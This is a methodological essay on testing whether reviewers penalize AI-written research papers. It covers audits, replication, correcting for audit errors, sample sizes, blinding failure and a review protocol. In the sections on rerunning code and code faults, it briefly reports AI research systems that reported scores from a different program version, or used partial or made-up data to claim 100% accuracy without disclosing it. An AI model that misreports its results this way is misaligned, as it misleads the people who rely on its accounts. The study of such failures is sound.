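Ansari and colleagues also repeated 200 of the questions with the models' names shown. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so most of it must come from the text. Because the names were all true, this test cannot show how a judge would react to a false one. Testing that requires varying the label separately from the real author, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the clinical answers when the study appeared. Their verdicts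 could show whether the models rank their own wrong answers too high or only favor their own correct answers that other judges undervalue.

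## Confirming correctness afterwards by replication and code audit

Research papers don't come with an answer key. Experimenters can plant errors in a few manuscripts, but to study the papers that people and AI systems really submit, they have to find out which ones are right. They can do this in four ways:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Why a correct paper may fail | Main cost |
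|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | The code and data produce the reported numbers | Faults in the code, data or design | Missing files, other software versions, random variation | Computing time and repairs |
| Audit the code | The auditor found no fault in the analysis | Subtle faults, invented data | The auditor mistakes an unusual choice for a fault | Expert hours, or a small fee for an AI auditor |
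| Repeat the study with new data | The finding appears again | Mistakes that both studies share | Chance, or different conditions | Often as much as the original study |
| Check the proofs | The theorem follows from its assumptions | Gaps that the checker overlooks | The checker misunderstands a step | Expert hours |

### Rerunning the code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) defines a study as computationally reproducible if other people can get its findings from the authors' data and code. Many studies fail this test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which researchers picked 204 papers at random from *Science*, requested the data and code from the authors, and reproduced the findings of 26%.

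In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers that five AI research systems had written on computer systems problems. They reran the code for 60, and the score matched the paper in 42. Some of the other 18 papers were wrong. In four, the AI system had reported the score of a different version of its program from the one it submitted, such as 25.39 instead of 22.79. But some programs crashed because the system had left out helper files, and some scores differed by 2% to 3% because nobody had fixed the program's random choices in advance.

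A matching score doesn't prove that a paper is correct either. One system had to arrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. Its program moved values between columns, which raised the score but ruined the table. Rerunning that program gives the same high score. Another system, DeepScientist, passed 11 of 12 reruns, but the code matched the described method in only 5 of its 15 papers. ScientistOne, which did best in this audit, is Meng and colleagues' own system.

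Comparing a paper's numbers with its saved output takes less work than a rerun but is a weaker check. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an automatic check that traces each reported number to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, results file and log. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of the 23.

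### Looking for faults in the code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave the AI research system The AI Scientist v2 a classification task in which 20% of the test labels were deliberately wrong. A program that used the data as given could score at most about 80%, but two runs reported 100%, and a rerun would probably have confirmed that score. Inspection showed that in these and several other runs the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

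They also measured how well an AI auditor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, detects data leakage, where a program trains on the data meant for testing it. Half of the 200 projects had leakage, much of it planted. With only the paper, the auditor reported leakage in 47% of the projects that had it and 56% of those that didn't, so it was no better than guessing. When it also had the code and logs, it reported leakage in 83% of the projects that had it and 22% of those that didn't.

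Even the better auditor would raise mostly false alarms at a venue where leakage is rare. If one paper in ten has leakage, the auditor correctly flags 8.3% of all papers and wrongly flags 19.8%, so about seven in ten flagged papers have no leakage. A person should confirm each reported fault before experimenters count the paper as flawed.

An auditor's error rates also depend on its instructions. Dong had an AI auditor read programs that each solved one step of a scientific problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions focused on the step, it flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. Some programs may have been mislabeled as correct or defective, because other experts had found contradictory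 instructions and faulty reference answers in the test collection.

### Checking proofs and choosing what counts as flawed

A proof can be wrong even if its theorem is true. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a published proof that a method never gives two different graphs the same representation. The proof assumed that graphs with the same overall representation must also match node by node, which doesn't follow. Another argument might establish the theorem, so experimenters have to decide whether "correct" means that the theorem is true or that the paper proves it. Proof-checking software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, but someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem.

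Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. Of the mistakes it reported, 54% were in mathematics or formulas. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 errors they had planted in copies of their own papers.

The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so treating any mistake as a flaw would leave almost no correct papers to compare. It reported a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, but even that category is too broad. It includes a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million, which could confuse readers without affecting the main result. Auditors also disagree about which mistakes are serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classified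 76 as substantive and the researchers 86, but only 62 were classified as substantive by both.

### Why a failed replication does not prove a flaw

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 20 published papers based on a large US cancer registry. The agent wrote its own code from the papers' descriptions. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims, which for numbers meant coming within 5%, and came close on another 3.5%. The researchers then classified the 420 claims that it failed to reproduce:

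| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or changed data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Mistakes by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper did not fully specify the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Suspected mistakes in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |
| Unresolved | 26 | 6.2% |

Missing data was the main problem. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its releases in 2022, so nobody can rebuild some older patient groups from current files. None of the categories is an error by the original authors, although some unresolved claims may be wrong. If experimenters had counted every failure as a flaw, they would have labeled hundreds of claims flawed without evidence against them.

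The agent also tested whether findings stayed the same under other reasonable analyses, and flagged 55 of the 579 it had fully reproduced. Experts reviewed ten of these. In nine, the agent had not shown that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion, and the tenth needed more work.

Repeating a study with new data can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose that 80 of 100 papers report a real effect and 20 do not, and that each replication detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly "confirms" a nonexistent one 5% of the time. Then 35 replications fail, but 16 of those 35 papers (46%) were right. If experimenters repeat the 35 failed replications and count only papers that fail twice as wrong, about 15% of those papers were right.

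The opposite problem, which is harder to fix, is that a careful study can report a false effect because of an unlucky sample. A replication will expose it, but the manuscript contains no mistake that a reviewer could have found. An audit is therefore the better standard for testing whether reviewers notice bad research, while new data is better for testing whether they predict what is true.

Citations, which Uchida used at the neuroscience conference, are easier to collect but don't show whether a paper is correct. They depend on a paper's age, its topic and the fame of its authors, and some researchers cite a paper to criticize it. Among the 20 cancer papers, the rank correlation between citations and the share of claims reproduced is about 0.1. A paper on bone sarcoma with 37 citations had the highest reproduction rate, 99.5%, and one on cervical cancer with 448 citations had the lowest,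 53.3%. This is weak evidence, because there are only 20 papers and the failures come mostly from missing data, but it gives no reason to substitute citations for checking.

### How reliable human and AI auditors are

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of AI reviewers at a real venue, the major AI conference AAAI-26. Each of 22,977 papers received one AI review without a score. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost less than $1 per paper.

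In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for identifying technical errors. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system, so the source label may have influenced their ratings.

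Biswas and colleagues therefore also used a language model to plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The review system found 64% of them, including 76% of flaws in correctness. It did far better than the human reviewers in the *BMJ* trials, although the papers and the planted errors were very different. Every paper in the test had a planted flaw, so the results do not show how often the system would report flaws in a sound paper.

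False alarms are easier to measure when experts examine each criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 manuscripts that *Nature* and its sister journals later published. They judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, and 79% of those from its worst. Among AI reviewers, GPT-5.2 scored 86%, Claude Opus 4.5 84% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 82%. In one false alarm, Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction in detail.

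These percentages describe the criticisms, not the papers. A reviewer can be right that a paper lacks error bars even when its main result is sound. A lack of criticism from a reviewer is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. In a later automated test, GPT-5.4 raised only 27% of the human criticisms that experts had rated correct, important and well supported.

The experts can be wrong. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But they rated most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most ratings fall in one category, and it was 0.82. On either measure, some papers will need a second auditor and someone to settle disagreements.

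Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes. Human experts tend to notice different things from AI auditors and from one another. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers' criticisms matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. AI auditors are useful for work that people skip, such as reading the code, which one expert admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long.

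### How audit errors create a false penalty

Suppose that reviewers are unbiased, and that they score correct papers three points higher than flawed ones. As before, 50% of AI papers and 80% of human papers are correct. Auditors pass 95% of the correct papers and, by mistake, 20% of the flawed ones. For 1,000 papers from each source, the results are:

| | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct papers that pass | 475 | 760 |
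| Flawed papers that pass | 100 | 40 |
| Flawed share of papers that pass | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| Correct papers that fail | 25 | 40 |
| Flawed papers that fail | 400 | 160 |
| Flawed share of papers that fail | 94.1% | 80.0% |

The "confirmed correct" AI papers include a larger share of flawed papers than the human ones, so their average score is lower by (0.174 − 0.050) × 3, or about 0.37 points. For the same reason, the AI papers that fail score about 0.42 points lower than the human ones that fail. An experimenter would find a penalty in both groups even though the reviewers are unbiased. Better auditing reduces this false penalty but doesn't eliminate it. If auditors passed only 5% of flawed papers, it would fall to about 0.11 points among "confirmed correct" papers.

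Randomly assigning the labels removes the difference in the share of flawed papers between conditions. If experimenters present the same AI papers with and without an AI label, 17.4% of the papers that pass are flawed in each condition, and unbiased reviewers give both conditions the same average score.

Audit errors still make the two conditional label gaps look closer together than they are, much as hidden flaws in "clean" manuscripts do. If the AI label lowers only the scores of flawed papers, by two points, the true gaps are 0 for correct papers and −2 for flawed ones. But 17.4% of the AI papers that pass the audit are flawed, so the measured gap among them is 0.174 × (−2), or −0.35. Among the AI papers that fail, it is −1.88.

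Experimenters can correct for this if they know how often auditors make mistakes. They can estimate that by secretly mixing in papers with planted errors, along with clean versions. If auditors pass a share a of correct papers and b of flawed ones, the true share of correct papers is

p = (share that passes − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the AI papers, this is (0.575 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.50. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Kim and colleagues used it to correct for the errors of an AI judge that classified pairs of criticisms as the same or different.

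With p, a and b, experimenters can work out the flawed share of the papers that pass, f1, and of those that fail, f0. If G1 and G0 are the measured label gaps in the two groups, the corrected gaps are

D1 = (f0 × G1 − f1 × G0) ÷ (f0 − f1)

D0 = [(1 − f1) × G0 − (1 − f0) × G1] ÷ (f0 − f1)

In the example, these recover 0 and −2. The correction assumes that the label affects missed flaws as much as caught ones. That is doubtful, because a flaw hidden well enough to fool an auditor may also fool a suspicious reviewer.

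### Auditing only accepted papers

Audits are expensive, so a venue may check only the papers it accepts. This creates *verification bias*, the distortion that arises when a paper's chance of being checked depends on its review outcome or source.

Suppose experimenters randomly divide 200 correct AI papers between labeled and blind review. Without a label, half the papers in each group would score 8 and half would score 6. The AI label lowers every score by one point, and the venue accepts papers that score at least 6.

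| Condition | Accepted | Rejected | Average of all papers | Average of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 with a score of 8, 50 with a score of 6 | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| AI label | 50 with a score of 7 | 50 with a score of 5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The true label gap is −1.0, but among accepted papers it is zero. The penalty removed half the labeled papers from the sample, and the ones that remain were better to begin with. Assigning labels at random doesn't prevent this, because the selection happens after reviewers have seen the labels.

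The simplest remedy is to audit a random sample of all submissions, whatever their scores. If a venue insists on checking every accepted paper, it can also check a random sample of rejected ones and weight each audited paper by

1 ÷ (probability of audit)

Suppose it audits one in five rejected papers, or 10 of the 50 in the example. Each of those 10 should then count five times. The labeled average is (50 × 7 + 10 × 5 × 5) ÷ 100, or 6.0, which restores the gap of −1.0. Without the weights, the labeled average would be 6.67 and the gap only −0.33. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, since ten papers stand in for fifty, and it can't help if rejected papers have no chance of an audit.

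A venue may also be unable to audit papers whose authors don't share enough material. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of the AI research systems it surveyed release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution logs that would let an outsider retrace a run. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) cites a study of 250 psychology articles in which very few authors had shared their analysis scripts. If careless authors share less, the papers that can be audited will be unusually sound. Experimenters can estimate each paper's chance of being audited from its field, source and score, and weight the papers accordingly, but this corrects only for differences they have recorded. Luo and colleagues recommend that venues require code and logs for AI-generated research, but for a fair comparison, human authors would have to submit them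 too.

Auditors should not know the label or the review scores. An auditor who knows a paper came from an AI system may search it harder and catch more of its flaws, making the error rates differ by source. An auditor who sees a low score may look for a reason to justify it. Some correct papers with low scores will then fail, and some flawed papers with high scores will pass, which distorts the sample much as auditing only accepted papers does.

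### Correct papers of unequal merit

Two correct papers can deserve different scores because they differ in importance, novelty or clarity. All 12 ScientistOne papers that Meng and colleagues reran had reported accurate scores, but an AI reviewer rated the system's 15 papers only 4.5 out of 10 on average and would have accepted six. Across all five systems, the papers did best on clarity, with averages of 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4, and worse on soundness, with 1.1 to 2.3. The same family of models wrote and reviewed the papers, so human reviewers might rate them differently.

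Comparing correct AI papers with correct human papers therefore does not isolate bias. If the AI papers are mostly routine extensions of earlier work and deserve a 6, while the human papers deserve a 7, fair reviewers will produce a gap of −1.0. Experimenters could also try to match the papers on novelty and importance, but they would again have to rely on reviewers' opinions. AI auditors would not help much, since the most common complaint about the AAAI-26 reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. Putting different labels on the same paper avoids the problem.

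Separate ratings for soundness, novelty, clarity and importance can then show which judgments the label changes. If the label lowers only the soundness rating of correct papers, reviewers probably suspect hidden errors. A lower clarity rating for identical text is harder to defend, because the reviewer has the whole text and the source's error rate doesn't affect how clear the text is. A lower novelty rating falls between the two, because a reviewer may reasonably suspect that an AI system has recycled someone else's idea but can check the literature.

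## How many submissions are needed, and what happens when blinding fails

Suppose experimenters want to detect a label gap of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. They use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which a result passes if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap must be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). The number of independent reviews they need in each arm, meaning each labeling condition, is therefore

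n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 ÷ 0.3)² = 392

Detecting the same gap among correct papers alone takes 392 reviews of correct papers in each arm. If an audit later confirms that 40% of the submissions are correct, reaching that number takes about 980 reviews per arm, or 1,960 in total. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of reviews needed.

### Testing whether the two gaps differ

It takes more reviews to show that the label affects correct and flawed papers differently. Let N be the total number of reviews, divided equally among labeled and blind reviews of correct and flawed papers, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scores. The standard errors are

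pooled gap: 2σ ÷ √N

D1 − D0: 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the difference between D1 and D0 is twice that of the pooled gap, because D1 and D0 each use only half the reviews and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. Detecting a difference of 0.3 therefore takes four times as many reviews as detecting a pooled gap of 0.3, or 3,136 instead of 784.

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He gets 16 by also assuming that the difference is half as large as the pooled effect, which multiplies the required sample size by another four. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the pooled effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If it does find a significant difference, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

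Whether that assumption suits research review depends on how the label works. In each row below, the pooled gap is −0.3 when half the papers are correct:

| Gap among correct papers (D1) | Gap among flawed papers (D0) | Difference | Total reviews needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.225 | −0.375 | 0.15 | 12,544 |
| −0.15 | −0.45 | 0.30 | 3,136 |
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 784 |

If the label lowers the scores of flawed papers only, a study large enough to detect the pooled gap can also detect the difference between the label's effects on flawed and correct papers. The test needs far more submissions if the label affects both kinds of paper, but one only slightly more than the other.

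An uneven mix of correct and flawed papers also raises the cost. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*, derive the variance of such a difference in clinical trials. If p is the share of correct papers, it is

4σ² ÷ [p(1 − p)N]

If 40% of the papers are correct, experimenters need only 4% more reviews than with an even split of correct and incorrect papers. If 10% are correct, they need 2.8 times as many as with an even split. If they plan for 40% but the audit confirms only 25% as correct, their chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 70%.

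Reichmann and colleagues recommend quota sampling, which fixes the number of participants of each kind in advance. Experimenters could do the same with papers by auditing a pool first and then sending reviewers equal numbers of correct and flawed ones. This would leave some audited papers unused. The mix of correct and flawed papers would also differ from the venue's, so experimenters would need to reweight the results to estimate the venue's pooled gap.

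### Many reviews of a few papers

The figure of 392 assumes independent reviews, but reviews of the same paper are not independent. An AI label might lower the score of a paper with a surprising result by a full point but not affect a routine paper's score. If experimenters test only four papers, their result depends heavily on which four they chose, no matter how many people review them.

Suppose the label's true effect varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.4, around an average of −0.3. If each paper receives both labeled and blind reviews, the squared standard error of the average gap is

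0.4² ÷ (number of papers) + 2 × 1.5² ÷ (reviews per arm)

Here 1.5 is the standard deviation among reviews of the same paper. With 392 reviews in each arm, the chance of detecting the gap depends on how many papers share them:

| Papers | Reviews of each paper, per arm | Standard error | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 0.23 | 26% |
| 28 | 14 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 98 | 4 | 0.11 | 75% |
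| 392 | 1 | 0.11 | 79% |

With four papers, even an unlimited number of reviewers would raise the chance to only about 32%. The figures for four papers are somewhat optimistic, because so few papers give a poor estimate of how much the effect varies.

An analysis that ignores the variation between papers gives a standard error of 0.11 in every row. With four papers, it would find a significant gap about 35% of the time even if the average effect across all papers were zero.

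Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that this problem is common in psychology, where participants often respond to a small set of words, faces or stories. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. The trials by Godlee and Okike each used one manuscript, so they could not measure variation between papers.

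Judd and colleagues recommend giving different participants different items when each person can respond to only a few. For example, dividing 30 people into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items, lets a study cover 45 items instead of 15 with no extra work for anyone. A conference already does something similar when it sends different papers to different reviewers.

Simonsohn (2025), however, argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten items can be enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations. He also objects to reporting only the average. In one experiment he reanalyzed, participants on average chose Black partners about equally often whether or not the partners struck a power pose (23% and 22%). But the pose made a significant difference for about half the individual partners, raising the choice rate for some and lowering it for others.

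An AI label could likewise raise some papers' scores and lower others', so experimenters should plot the score gap for each paper. Simonsohn's advice on how many papers to use suits experiments with planted errors, where researchers build each manuscript and want to know why a label changes its score. It doesn't help much with estimating the average penalty at a venue, because a few carefully chosen papers may not resemble the venue's submissions.

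Audits also affect the best number of papers. If the variation between papers stays the same and 40% of submissions are correct, experimenters who get one labeled and one blind review per paper need about 1,015 submissions and 2,030 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 among correct papers. With four reviews of each kind per paper, they need 280 submissions and 2,240 reviews, which means 210 more reviews but 735 fewer audits.

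### A model with reviewers and submissions

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates average effects while allowing for variation between reviewers and between papers. For the score that reviewer i gives submission j, it can take this form:

score = b0 + b1 × L + b2 × C + b3 × L × C + rᵢ + sⱼ + tⱼ × L + error

L is ½ for a labeled review and −½ for a blind one, and C is ½ for a correct submission and −½ for a flawed one. The term rᵢ is the reviewer's general leniency, sⱼ is the submission's merit apart from its correctness, and tⱼ is how much the label's effect on that submission differs from the average. With this coding, the model gives both conditional label gaps:

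D1 = b1 + b3 ÷ 2

D0 = b1 − b3 ÷ 2

so b3 equals D1 − D0. In the statistical language R, the lme4 package fits the model with one line:

`lmer(score ~ L * C + (1 | reviewer) + (L | submission))`

If reviewers read both labeled and unlabeled papers, `(L | reviewer)` should replace `(1 | reviewer)`, because some reviewers may respond to the label more strongly than others. If each reviewer reads only one paper, the reviewer term should be removed, because the model can't separate a reviewer's leniency from the error term.

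Judd and colleagues warn that a common mistake in specifying such models is to treat each reviewer's papers as if nobody else had read them, even when several reviewers read the same ones. The model then leaves out variation between papers, so researchers can find effects that would disappear with new papers.

Sample-size formulas rarely match a real review process, in which some reviewers drop out and papers receive unequal numbers of reviews. Experimenters can instead simulate a few thousand data sets with the gap they hope to detect, fit the model to each, and count how often they find the gap.

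### Reporting that there was no gap

A nonsignificant result does not show that the label has no effect. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* makes this point about tests of whether a treatment works better for some patients than others. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that trials are rarely large enough for such tests.

To claim that a label makes no important difference, experimenters must decide in advance how large a gap would matter, which is called the *equivalence margin*. To check a margin of 0.3 points, a venue could subtract 0.3 from the review scores of last year's AI papers and count how many decisions change. If that is more than the venue could tolerate, the margin should be smaller.

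Experimenters then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. They usually use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to testing at the 5% level that the gap is above −0.3 and, separately, that it is below 0.3. These three invented experiments all estimate a gap of −0.10 among correct papers:

| Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.43 to 0.23 | Inconclusive |
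| 0.107 | −0.28 to 0.08 | No gap large enough to matter |
| 0.04 | −0.17 to −0.03 | A real penalty, but too small to matter |

The first two results are both nonsignificant, but only the second is evidence against an important penalty. If the true gap is zero, an experiment needs about 428 independent reviews of correct papers per arm for an 80% chance of finding such evidence. With a margin of 0.15, it needs about 1,713 per arm.

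Experimenters must set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has already seen an interval of −0.28 to 0.08 may be tempted to choose 0.3 to fit it. They also need a separate margin for D1 − D0 if they want to claim that the label affects correct and flawed work equally. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, advises researchers to state which subgroup analyses they planned in advance and to report differences between subgroups with confidence intervals, not just p-values.

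### When blind reviewers recognize the source

All these calculations assume that blind reviewers don't know the source, but removing authors' names doesn't guarantee that. McNutt and colleagues sent 127 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* to two reviewers each, and removed the names of authors and institutions from one copy, chosen at random. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports that blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers. Blinding failed about as often in Godlee's trial.

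A reviewer can recognize an AI paper without being told who wrote it. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested this with one-page research proposals. For each of eight projects, a graduate student or postdoc wrote one proposal and three AI systems from 2025 wrote one each. All 32 proposals followed the same template. The researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar of the human-written ones so that typos wouldn't identify them.

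Four senior physicists, who were also authors of the study, judged whether each proposal came from a human or an AI system and then scored it. They identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. They suspected AI when a proposal looked "too clean", cited nothing or had a timeline in round numbers. They took specific citations, insider jargon and the word "we" as signs of a human author. One reviewer chose "AI" for a proposal after having "already selected two humans."

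Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Suppose that a share k of reviewers truly know the source, and that the others guess "AI" with probability g, whoever wrote the proposal. Then

AI proposals: k + (1 − k) × g = 0.79

human proposals: k + (1 − k) × (1 − g) = 0.72

Adding the two equations gives 1 + k = 1.51, so k is 0.51 and g is about 0.57. Reviewers therefore knew the source about half the time.

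Now suppose that knowing a paper came from an AI system lowers its score by G points. In the labeled arm, every reviewer knows, so the average falls by G. In the "blind" arm, 51% know anyway, so that average falls by 0.51 × G. The measured label gap is therefore

(1 − 0.51) × G = 0.49 × G

A true penalty of one point would look like half a point. To detect a true gap of 0.3, experimenters would need about 1,630 independent reviews of correct papers per arm instead of 392.

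This correction depends on several assumptions:

- Reviewers either know the source or have no idea. In practice, many have a suspicion.
- Those who have no idea guess "AI" equally often for human and AI papers, and their guesses don't affect their scores. If every blind reviewer who guessed "AI" lowered the score by G, 79% would do so, and the measured gap would be only 0.21 × G.
- Reviewers who work out the source react like those who are told, and everyone in the labeled arm notices and believes the label.
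- Reviewers at the venue recognize AI papers as often as the four physicists did. Those physicists were looking for signs of AI, which an ordinary reviewer might not do.

The estimate of one half is also imprecise. It comes from 96 judgments of AI proposals and 32 of human ones. Even if the judgments were independent, k could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.69. They were not, because the same four people made them all, and their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

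False labels don't avoid the problem, because a reviewer who recognizes a human paper may not believe a label that attributes it to AI, which would weaken the label's effect.

Unequal recognition can also distort which papers a penalty seems to affect most. Suppose the true gap is −1.0 for both correct and flawed AI papers, but blind reviewers recognize 70% of the flawed ones and only 30% of the correct ones. The measured gaps are then −0.7 for correct papers and −0.3 for flawed ones. The label would appear to lower the scores of correct papers more, although it lowers both equally.

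### Marks of AI in the structure of a paper

Flawed papers may well be easier to recognize, because some signs of AI writing are also weaknesses. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on the same research problems and checked them for six patterns, including sections that repeat earlier ones, citations that the text never relates to other work, and tables that no other section mentions. Together, these patterns identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. Binoculars, a detector that examines only the prose, identified it in 68.7%.

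Picking the AI paper out of a pair is easier than judging one paper alone. When Oh and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human papers, the combined measure caught 27% of the AI papers. All the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, so some of the difference between the human and AI papers may reflect quality rather than authorship.

A program counted or classified these patterns, so the results do not show that human reviewers notice them. But ICLR submissions with more of them received lower ratings, including for soundness. Reviewers could therefore be reacting to the patterns, either as signs of AI or as faults.

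AI reviewers may be almost impossible to blind. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly classified all 32 proposals as AI or human. The models scored the AI proposals nearly a point higher than the human ones on a five-point scale, whereas the physicists gave both kinds about 3.5. Reviewers who recognize AI work don't always penalize it, so experimenters can't assume whether recognition will raise or lower blind scores.

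### Rewriting every submission in one style

One response to failed blinding is to have a language model rewrite every submission in the same style before review. Correcting the grammar was not enough in Liu and colleagues' experiment. More thorough rewriting might hide more, but it can also change the research that reviewers are supposed to judge.

Oh and colleagues gave a language model a list of the AI patterns in each paper and asked it to revise the paper. In one paper, it deleted a repeated sentence along with four citations. In another, it put references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion, and most of them added nothing to the argument. When the researchers had a second model check each change against the experiment's records and undo unsupported ones, the papers moved closer to human levels on all six measures, but a gap remained.

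Rewriting is especially risky in an experiment that depends on known errors. The model might correct a planted mistake, make a false claim so vague that it is no longer false, or introduce an error into a correct version. Auditors should therefore check the rewritten text that reviewers will read.

Some features that reveal the source are also evidence of quality. In Liu and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers inferred a human author from specific parameter ranges and from plans to test a method on simulations before using real data. Removing these details would make the source harder to guess, but it would also make a good proposal worse. And if every paper sounds machine-written, reviewers may suspect AI wrote all of them, so the "blind" scores would already include some of the penalty for suspected AI authorship.

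A light edit that removes obvious clues is safer if experimenters also measure how often reviewers still recognize the source. They should ask reviewers about the source only after all scores are in, because asking earlier would draw attention to it. Even then, some reviewers may guess "AI" because they think the paper is poor. Excluding everyone who guesses correctly would therefore remove more of the low scores and distort the blind average. The main analysis should keep all reviewers in their randomly assigned groups.

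### A protocol

Before the first review, the experimenters deposit a time-stamped plan that states the margins, the model and the rule for classifying a paper as flawed. They then proceed in this order:

1. **Sampling.** Draw submissions at random from everything the venue receives, including papers it would reject. For a gap of 0.3 among correct papers, the earlier assumptions call for about 280 AI submissions with four reviews in each arm. If half the blind reviewers recognize AI papers, the experiment needs nearly four times as many. Include human submissions too, so that reviewers can't assume every paper came from AI.
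2. **Labels.** Randomly assign each reviewer to see no source, an AI label or a human label on every paper. Put the label where reviewers can't miss it, and specify what the AI system did. Make any edits for style before this step, and give every arm the same text.
3. **Review.** Ask reviewers what share of AI papers they expect to be correct before they start reading. Collect an overall score, separate ratings for soundness and clarity, and a list of errors. After the last score, ask whether they remember the label or, in the blind arm, how likely they think it is that AI wrote each paper.
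4. **Blind audit.** Have auditors who know neither the labels nor the scores check every sampled submission in the version that reviewers read. Include papers of known correctness to estimate the auditors' error rates.
5. **Preregistered analysis.** Fit the mixed model and report D1, D0 and D1 − D0 with intervals, comparing each with its margin. Plot the gap for every submission. Report corrections for audit errors and for recognized sources separately, with the assumptions behind each, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on them.
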